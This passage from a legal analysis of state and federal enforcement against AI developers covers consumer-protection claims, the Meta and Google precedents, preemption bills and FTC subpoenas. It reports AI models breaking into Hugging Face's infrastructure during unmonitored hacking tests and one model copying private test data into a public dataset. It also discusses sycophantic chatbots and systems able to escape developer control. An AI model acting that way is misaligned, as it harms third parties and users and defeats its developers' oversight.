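The states' best option is to challenge what OpenAI told the public. A company that advertises its products as carefully tested is making a claim to consumers, and the intrusion could be evidence that the claim was false. For example, if OpenAI had told customers before July that it monitored its most capable models throughout testing, its own August report would contradict that statement. The false assurance would be the violation, so the state would not have to prove that the attack on Hugging Face injured a consumer. The October plaintiffs have made a similar argument about ChatGPT's safety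 testing.

OpenAI has some good replies. A false statement has to matter to a reasonable consumer, and someone who pays for help with homework may not care how the company tests a prototype. Large businesses that buy OpenAI's models might care much more, but they are not the ones these statutes usually protect. General assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are usually too vague to be deceptive. OpenAI can also argue that customers got a safer product than the one it tested. In an evaluation after the incident, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is the company's own measurement, but if it is right, claims about ChatGPT's safety may have been true even though the test went wrong.

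A state could also challenge OpenAI's statements after the intrusion became public. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird accused the company of having "downplayed the severity of this breach". The first post did not mention the sightings in May, and an omission can be deceptive. But OpenAI described those findings as preliminary and disclosed the sightings about five weeks later, so the case would be weak unless emails showed that the company had deliberately withheld them.

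A state that could not find a false statement could still allege unfairness, but it would have to show a substantial injury. Small harms to many people can add up to one. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software into their accounts. If 100,000 users in a state each spent ten minutes doing so, they would have lost nearly 17,000 hours in total. Courts disagree about whether time spent on precautions counts as an injury. If it does, the rest of the test favours the states. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the harm, since they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A state could also accept that the tests are valuable but argue that running them unmonitored was not. OpenAI already had the monitoring software, so using it would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm.

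Courts have accepted poor security as an unfair practice before. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sue a hotel chain over weak defences that had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. The guests were Wyndham's own customers, whereas most people affected in July were Hugging Face's customers. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order to run a "reasonable" data-security programme because it was too vague to enforce. An order to test models "in a controlled and responsible way" would have the same defect, so a state would need to ask for specific measures, such as continuous monitoring of every hacking test and a named person with authority to stop it.

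Not every state can take this route. Alabama's act has no general ban on unfair practices, so Marshall would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was unconscionable or deceptive.

Data-privacy law may be the states' weakest option on the facts known so far, even though it seems the natural fit for a "data breach". Breach-notification statutes generally put the duty to notify on the company that held the data, which was Hugging Face, and it would be perverse for the states to penalise the victim of the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models obtained some private data and that GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset, but neither company has reported that the models took personal information about residents of the states that wrote the letter. The most likely individual victims are the owners of the accounts that the models used, and there are few of them.

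Hugging Face has the clearest claim but has shown no public interest in making one. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and the two companies have been working together on the investigation. Negligence law covers carelessness that damages someone who is not a customer, so it would probably suit a claim by Hugging Face much better than consumer-protection law suits a claim by Alabama.

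### The nonprofits' suit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund want to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported. This is far more than the fifteen attorneys general had requested. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the nonprofits.

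They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and argue that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they want the court to find unlawful:

- building AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves;
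- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

California's law suits a case about the July intrusion better than Alabama's. The California law covers business practices in general, including those that harm competitors, so it matters less that Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer. It also lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws. The claim about hacking could draw on California's computer-crime statute, if the nonprofits can get around the requirement that someone acted knowingly. No comparable statute forbids a company from developing superintelligence, so for that claim the nonprofits would have to rely on nuisance law or persuade the judge that the work is unfair in itself.

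Much of the case relies on warnings from the companies' own leaders. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These quotations would help prove that the companies knew of the risk, but they don't show that a particular model is dangerous or that training it breaks a law.

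Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs, which would include the nonprofits, to show that the unlawful practice caused them to lose money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, so Public Citizen and the others may qualify if they can document that they did so. Bonta could bring the same claim without that proof, and could seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which private plaintiffs cannot.

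A judge may also doubt that a court should decide whether to halt an industry's main line of research. California courts sometimes decline to hear claims under this law when a ruling would involve them in complex economic policy, as this one would. By contrast, the fifteen attorneys general asked one company to suspend one kind of test until it had better controls, and a judge could supervise that. The eight states that sued in October are seeking something between the two, since some of them also want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

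None of the five companies had filed a response by 13 November, and no ruling has been reported. Some of them also face a separate lawsuit. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report that the suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing with one another to slow AI development. A company that stops under a court order has a much better defence against that accusation than one that stops by agreement with its rivals.

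## How the states' earlier investigation of Meta proceeded

No state has yet taken a chatbot developer to trial, so the closest guide to where the June investigation of OpenAI might lead is the states' earlier investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. That investigation began in November 2021 and ended in August 2026, eight days after a trial opened, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and limit how long teenagers can use its apps.

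### The inquiry and the lawsuits

In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Meta to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. That September, The Wall Street Journal published reports based on internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. A bipartisan group began a national investigation of Instagram in November, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Eight states led it: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont.

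Meta and the states signed agreements in 2021 and 2023 that paused the deadlines for suing. The states could keep reading documents without losing their older claims, and Meta delayed a public complaint against it.

On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in a federal court in California. Nine other attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, sued in their own jurisdictions. Half of the states that had led the investigation (Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont) sued separately, so leading a joint inquiry doesn't commit a state to a joint lawsuit. By June 2026, 29 states remained in the federal case.

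The states accused Meta of designing features that made teenagers use its apps compulsively, and of telling the public that the apps were safe. They also alleged that it broke COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

### Which claims survived

In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the deception claims proceed, as MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Consumer Protection Claims By State Attorneys General* reported. But she ruled that Section 230 barred much of the unfairness case, so the states could rely on only three kinds of feature: filters that alter a user's appearance, tools for limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts.

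On 10 April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the state's claims over Instagram's design, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reported that on 10 August a federal appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 made it immune from the lawsuits.

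Meta also asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. She refused on 29 June because a jury could reasonably find for the states on deception, unfairness and children's data (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also ruled partly for the states on children's data, finding that Meta had not followed COPPA's rules on notice and parental consent. On that claim, the jury would only have to decide whether those rules applied to Meta.

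### What the internal documents contributed

The states used Meta's own records to contradict its executives. In 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." But a 2019 internal presentation had described addiction as common on Instagram, especially among older teenage girls, and one employee had written that "some of our users are addicted to our products".

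Meta replied that an employee's opinion does not prove what an executive knew. This mattered because, by Meta's count, 13 of the states had to prove some form of knowledge. The states answered with emails, including one from 2019 that gave Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, statistics on "problematic use" and copied Mosseri. Zuckerberg also said yes under oath when the states' lawyers asked whether Meta knew that such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

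As evidence of the knowledge or recklessness that Colorado requires, the states had a document about teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, with the added comment "This presents opportunities for us." Another document suggested that Meta's time-limit tools served as "proof points" for the public but did little to change behaviour.

The states chose these passages from a very large archive, and an employee's remark about addiction is not a medical finding. The judge had to decide only whether a jury could believe the states, and she had to read the evidence in their favour.

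### How Meta's defences fared

Meta's main defence was that its statements could not be false because the standard psychiatric manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the executives had denied addiction without referring to any diagnosis. A jury could therefore consider "addiction" as an ordinary listener would have understood it, and ask whether Meta had designed the apps to make teenagers use them compulsively.

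She also rejected the idea that a free app falls outside consumer-protection law, reasoning that Meta's users exchange their personal data for the service. Meta argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected some of the disputed statements because they were testimony to Congress. That argument failed because the states had evidence that Meta later promoted the testimony to the public.

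Meta called 62 other statements "puffery", the legal term for praise too vague to mislead anyone. The judge declined to assess them individually because they might be deceptive as part of a wider campaign. She was also annoyed that neither side had given her a full list of the more than 100 disputed statements. Some of Meta's defences might have done better if its lawyers had applied them to specific sentences.

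### The trial and the settlement

The trial, which opened on 18 August 2026, tested the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. A lawyer for the states told the jury that Meta had put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*. Mosseri had started testifying, and Zuckerberg was due to follow, when the two sides settled on 26 August (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). They had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (State attorneys general and Meta, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day it was reached.

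Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed the settlement and will receive at least $12.2 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not sign. Meta had told the court in July that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion. The maximum payment is about 1.2% of that amount and, spread over ten years, less than 1% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

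The settlement's restrictions may matter more to Meta than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has and mute most notifications during school hours. Like counts and notifications were not among the three features that the judge had left in the unfairness case, so the settlement may restrict more than a court would have.

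Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and families and school districts can still sue it.

The settlement also limits how often Meta's age checks can be wrong, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If Meta uses its own system, within two years it must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 5% of those aged 13 to 15. OpenAI's age-prediction system reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors, so it would probably fail that test.

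If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept terms similar to Meta's, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the states can collect up to $5 billion more. The agreement also allows for new social apps that become popular with teenagers, but it excludes AI chatbots, so any time limits on ChatGPT would have to be set separately.

As of early December 2026, the settlement is in force, but most of the changes to the apps are not yet due. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the night-time block, and it is too early to know whether they will reduce harm.

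### New Mexico's separate cases

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta separately in December 2023, after investigators posed as children on its apps. On 24 March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties, the act's maximum of $5,000 for each violation. The jury concluded that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

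ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported that in August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes. The order also caps minors' use at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta said after the March verdict that it would appeal, and no ruling on an appeal has been reported.

The state has since won a much larger sum in a case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. A jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported on 21 October that a judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion. If the whole sum consisted of $5,000 penalties, it would represent five million violations in a state of about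 2.1 million people. A court can reach such a number only by counting each false statement many times, for example once for every user. An appeals court may well reduce the award, since the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

New Mexico's first case alone produced awards of $942 million. Minnesota, with more than twice the population, will get at most $307 million from the multistate deal, but its payments do not depend on an appeal.

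### Google's location-tracking settlement

The states' investigation of Google ended without a trial. In August 2018, the Associated Press reported that Google kept recording people's movements after they had turned off a setting called Location History. A second setting, on by default, also collected the data. Attorneys general opened an inquiry led by Oregon and Nebraska, and on 14 November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million.

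Google also agreed to show users more information when they turn a location setting on or off, to make the key facts about tracking hard to miss, and to explain on a dedicated page what it collects and why. Because the case was about deception, most of these terms concern disclosure, and Google could keep collecting location data as long as it was clear about doing so.

The company said the investigation concerned policies it had changed years before, but it still paid. If OpenAI made the same argument about earlier versions of ChatGPT, it probably would not persuade the states to drop their investigation.

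The 40 states received an average of just under $10 million. Arizona, which had sued Google alone in May 2020, settled for $85 million in October 2022, and California got $93 million a year later.

### How long the cases took

The table also includes two other multistate investigations, one into the Equifax data breach and one into TikTok's effects on young users. The TikTok investigation led 14 attorneys general to sue in October 2024.

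| Case | Inquiry began | First lawsuit | Outcome | Time from start to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, multistate | September 2017 | Filed with the settlement | Up to $600 million and security changes, July 2019 | 22 months |
| Google location data, 40 states | After August 2018 | None before the settlement | $391.5 million and clearer disclosures, November 2022 | About 4 years |
| Google location data, Arizona | After August 2018 | May 2020 | $85 million, October 2022 | About 4 years |
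| Meta, multistate | November 2021 | October 2023 | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion and limits on teenagers' use, August 2026 | 57 months |
| Meta, New Mexico's child-safety case | Not public | December 2023 | $942 million and a monthly cap, August 2026 | 32 months from the lawsuit |
| TikTok, multistate | March 2022 | October 2024 | No multistate settlement by August 2026 | More than 53 months |

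If the June investigation of OpenAI followed the Meta timetable, the coalition would sue in about May 2028 and settle in March 2031. Equifax settled much faster, but nobody disputed its breach, and the states did not have to prove that a product's design was harmful. Eight states already sued OpenAI in October 2026 without waiting for a long inquiry.

These cases don't show how often such investigations succeed. They are well known because most produced large payments, and attorneys general rarely announce when they close an investigation without acting. Even among the successes, Meta's settlement is an outlier. *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) compares it with the next-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years. States also lose in court. In 2023, an Indiana judge dismissed the state's two lawsuits against TikTok,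 though an appeals court later revived them. Calculating a success rate would require a list of every investigation the states had opened, and no such list is public.

### What carries over to a chatbot developer

The kinds of evidence about engagement that mattered in the Meta case should also be useful in the OpenAI investigation. The Meta case suggests that the most valuable records are internal studies of heavy use, together with proof that executives received them. OpenAI's claim that it does not optimise for time spent is close to what Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told a senator who asked whether the company wanted people to use its services for longer: "that is not actually how we build our products." The states could make the same argument against OpenAI if its product teams had targets for minutes of use, but if they had none, the company's claim may be true.

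OpenAI's motive for keeping users engaged is less obvious than Meta's. Advertisers provided nearly all of Meta's revenue in 2024, so more time on its apps meant more money. ChatGPT had no advertisements until February 2026, and a long conversation with a free user uses OpenAI's computing power. The states could still argue that people who become attached to a chatbot are more likely to pay for a subscription.

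The ruling on free services would help a state whose residents use ChatGPT without paying, because OpenAI, like Meta, benefits from their data. A state could also challenge OpenAI's safety claims, including those about protective tools, as the states did with Meta. If OpenAI's staff had described parental controls as good publicity that few families used, a state would quote them, as the 29 states quoted Meta's staff on time limits. But when the states sued Meta, they had more than a decade of research on social media to draw on. Research on chatbots and mental health is much newer, so OpenAI could more easily argue that its executives could not have known of a danger.

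The Section 230 rulings are a poor guide to the OpenAI investigation because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. States may therefore be able to challenge more of the product than they could with Instagram. They might find the harm harder to prove, though, because every ChatGPT conversation is different, while millions of teenagers saw the same like counts and filters on Instagram. A state would need to study a large sample of conversations or run its own tests.

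ChatGPT also changes faster than Instagram. Meta's 2019 research was still relevant to Instagram when the states sued four years later. OpenAI replaces its models within months, so a study of the overly flattering GPT-4o from April 2025 would reveal little about the version of ChatGPT in use in 2028.

A court order against OpenAI would also be harder to write. A two-hour limit makes sense for any version of Instagram, but a ban on sycophancy would need a definition that also works for future models. The Meta settlement deals with a similar problem in age checks by setting maximum error rates and requiring outside testers to measure them every year. States could ask for a similar limit on how often ChatGPT endorses a delusion in a standard test, but they and OpenAI would first have to agree on the test.

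## Federal preemption and the FTC's investigation

Congress could block some state action against AI companies by passing a law that overrides state law, which is called preemption. Members of Congress have proposed this for AI several times since May 2025, but none of the bills had passed by early December 2026. President Donald Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The bills would mostly override state laws written specifically for AI, whereas the June investigation of OpenAI appears to rest on general consumer-protection statutes. Whether the investigation could continue under any of these bills would therefore depend mainly on the bill's exemptions.

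The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, has begun its own investigation of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

### The moratorium that failed in 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Taken alone, that wording might have covered New York's section 349 whenever the attorney general applied it to a chatbot.

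But the bill exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law" that treated AI in the same way as other systems with "comparable functions", according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, concluded that this would potentially leave consumer-protection law unaffected. An advertising case would have fitted the exemption easily, because a false safety claim is unlawful whether it is about a search engine or a chatbot. A case about sycophancy would have been harder to fit, because OpenAI could have argued that no older product with a comparable function flatters its users, and that the state was inventing a rule for AI.

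In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium tied to $500 million in broadband funding. Its exemptions included laws on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The wording appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a statement by the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. She warned that technology companies would use the burden condition against lawsuits such as the states' case against Meta.

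Supporters considered this alarmist. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the amendment only added examples to an exemption that already covered unfair and deceptive practices. LawAI, a legal research group, expected the burden condition to cause significant litigation.

Cantwell's argument was stronger. OpenAI could have conceded that section 349 was a general law and still objected that a particular demand, such as retraining a model, was too burdensome. The House version had no condition about burden, so it might have protected consumer-protection statutes more than the version that named them.

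Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise. She told Axios (2025) that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The Senate then rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

### The executive order of December 2025

Late in 2025, Trump revived the idea of preemption by asking Congress to add it to the annual defence bill, but Congress did not. On 11 December, two days after the attorneys general sent their letter on sycophancy, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

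An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. This one gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge "State AI laws" that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants conditional on a promise not to enforce those laws.

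The order does not define what counts as a state AI law. Its one named example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has since replaced. A consumer-protection statute that covers all commerce is not an AI law in any ordinary sense, and the task force is not publicly known to have challenged one. Colorado's replacement act is harder to classify because its duties are specific to AI, but a breach counts as a deceptive trade practice. A successful federal challenge would probably remove those duties and leave the rest of the state's consumer-protection statute in force.

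The task force would also have trouble arguing that some state laws regulate beyond state borders, one of the legal grounds the order suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. New York would have an easier case than California did, because it would be protecting New Yorkers from what a company tells them.

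Trump's instruction to the FTC's chair is more relevant to the June investigation. He told the chair to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The theory is that a state that makes a model give false answers forces its developer to deceive people, which the FTC Act forbids. But a state that objects to sycophancy wants more truthful answers. OpenAI might find the theory more useful against an order to withhold accurate information from teenagers, for instance about extreme diets. A court would still have to agree, since an FTC policy statement does not bind judges and the FTC Act does not expressly override state law.

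Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety. That exception applies only to the draft law and does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law in court.

### The bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, eight days before New York served its subpoena, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also write existing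 federal AI programmes into law.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The headline overstates the bill's reach, because a state that investigates misleading advertisements or a broken delete button is not targeting model development.

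Sycophancy is again the difficult subject because it comes from training. If New York won an order about how OpenAI rewards its models' answers, the company could argue that the state was regulating development. New York could reply that section 349 applies to deception and unfairness wherever they occur. The draft would be a much greater threat to Arkansas's request for limits on self-improving models and to California's transparency act for frontier developers.

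A safety group also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The White House and Congress were also discussing a deal that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for support for child online safety legislation. They had no agreement or bill text on the day of the subpoena, when Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) covered the talks and presented the investigation as an example of what states could lose. That was speculative, since the investigation did not appear to depend on an AI law.

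By September, Senate negotiators had a more ambitious draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

Whether the Senate draft would affect the June investigation depends on how it defines a state AI law and who could enforce the new duty. If state attorneys general could enforce it, as they can the children's privacy law COPPA, the states might gain more than they lost, because they could sue over a carelessly designed chatbot without having to show that the company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty and the draft overrode general state statutes as applied to AI, the investigation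 might have to end.

### The argument over regulation by lawsuit

Supporters of preemption object mainly to what the executive order calls a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A start-up with ten employees cannot hire lawyers in every state the way a company the size of OpenAI can. Some supporters, including Cruz, have called for a "learning period" in which Congress could work out national rules before states set their own. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access for an initial three years. The act is an imperfect precedent because it restricted taxes and left states free to prosecute online fraud.

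Supporters of federal preemption have a stronger case against consumer-protection suits than against AI statutes. A legislature that passes an AI law tells companies in advance what to do, while an attorney general who alleges unfairness asks a judge to decide, perhaps years later, whether a design was unlawful all along. Companies are left to guess how much flattery from a chatbot is lawful and how large a penalty might be.

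Settlements add to the problem because most of these cases never produce a ruling that other companies could follow. A defendant facing enormous penalties may also accept restrictions that no legislature voted for, as Meta did when it agreed to hide like counts from teenagers. Meta must now reconcile the settlement's daily time limit with New Mexico's monthly cap. An AI company under a dozen such orders might follow the strictest one in every state, which would let one state's judge set policy for the whole country.

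A moratorium on AI-specific laws would do little to limit state enforcement against AI companies. It would prevent a state from writing a precise rule, such as one on when a chatbot must refer a user to a crisis line, but the attorney general could still sue under a vague one. Companies that want clear standards would do better with a federal law that includes them, as both 2026 drafts do.

In November 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They argued that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would stop states from responding quickly to new risks, particularly to children and older people. States had already passed laws on sexual deepfakes, rent-setting software and chatbots that are not disclosed as AI, while Congress had passed no general AI law to replace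 them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote separately that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", according to State AG Report.

In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court described unfair business practices as an area that states have traditionally regulated. Judges are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to displace state law in such an area, which helps the states when a federal law is ambiguous but not when Congress plainly overrides them.

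Not every attorney general opposes preemption in principle. Colorado's Phil Weiser wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce effective federal standards. He wrote that broad preemption would be a mistake until Congress had such a framework. His concession is notable because Colorado appears to be one of the leaders of the June investigation.

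The attorneys general took a firmer line after the Hugging Face intrusion. In September 2026, 26 of them, including those of New York, Colorado and California, asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately, with federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and international cooperation to slow AI development. They also wanted a ban on preempting state laws and full authority for states to enforce the federal ones, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

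The demand for both powers is open to criticism because a company could face a federal standard, 50 state interpretations of it, and different state laws on the same subject. The attorneys general also have an obvious interest in keeping their authority. Their best reply is that Congress has debated preemption since May 2025 without passing anything to protect the public.

Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, only Arizona signed the September letter. The other seven do not necessarily support preemption. Idaho and Kansas, for example, signed the 2025 letter against it.

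### The FTC's study and investigation

In September 2025, nine months before the June subpoena, the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm to children, enforce their age limits, and use what people tell the chatbots. New York's list included several of these topics, though the FTC did not mention sycophancy or older users.

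The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Companies have to answer, but the result is usually a report. These studies can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video streaming companies to explain their data practices, and it published its findings in September 2024.

The present investigation is different because it could lead to a lawsuit. The FTC opened it in the summer of 2026, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September. *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位* (杨), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a senior FTC official told the New York Post that the investigation had begun before the Hugging Face intrusion, which then accelerated it. The official also said that the agency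 was not yet asking the companies to stop or change anything.

On 14 October, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The subpoenas are not public, so this account of their contents comes from an anonymous source, as does the account of New York's subpoena. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

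The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its share offering to investors. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Without knowing who else received a demand, we cannot tell whether the FTC singled the company out, as that warning might suggest.

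Anthropic also warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

### How the FTC's powers compare with the states'

| | FTC | States investigating OpenAI since June |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Probably each state's own consumer-protection statute |
| Known targets | OpenAI and Anthropic, with demands to other organisations planned | OpenAI |
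| Reported subjects | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Nine subjects, including minors, seniors, engagement and sycophancy |
| Penalty for a first violation | Usually none under the general ban | Up to $5,000 per violation in New York, and more in some cases |
| Refunds for consumers | Possible, but slow and difficult | Available in New York |

The FTC can investigate nationwide without persuading dozens of independent officials to join, but it has weaker powers than the states to obtain money from companies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers in federal court. The agency can still win refunds through a longer process if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A deliberate lie about safety would meet that test more easily than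 bad chatbot design would.

The agency's orders can still be severe. They often last 20 years, and a company can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2021, the FTC also made Everalbum, a photo app developer, delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. An order to delete or retrain a leading AI model would cost far more than most state penalties, so Anthropic's warning about design changes is reasonable. But the Everalbum order came from a settlement over misused data, and the FTC would have less reason to demand the same remedy for an incident during security testing.

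There is no public evidence that the FTC and the June coalition are coordinating. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, but nothing in the reporting connects the two events. The FTC may share documents with state investigators who promise to keep them confidential, and it has worked with states before. In 2019, the FTC and the states announced their settlements with Equifax on the same day. Coordination would save OpenAI from producing the same marketing and privacy records twice, but it would also let the FTC and the states use each other's findings.

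### The federal position in December 2026

The Trump administration objects to state AI laws as a burden on the industry, yet its FTC is investigating two leading AI companies under the same kind of general law that the states use. An FTC official told the New York Post that existing law was sufficient for the agency to act without waiting for new legislation.

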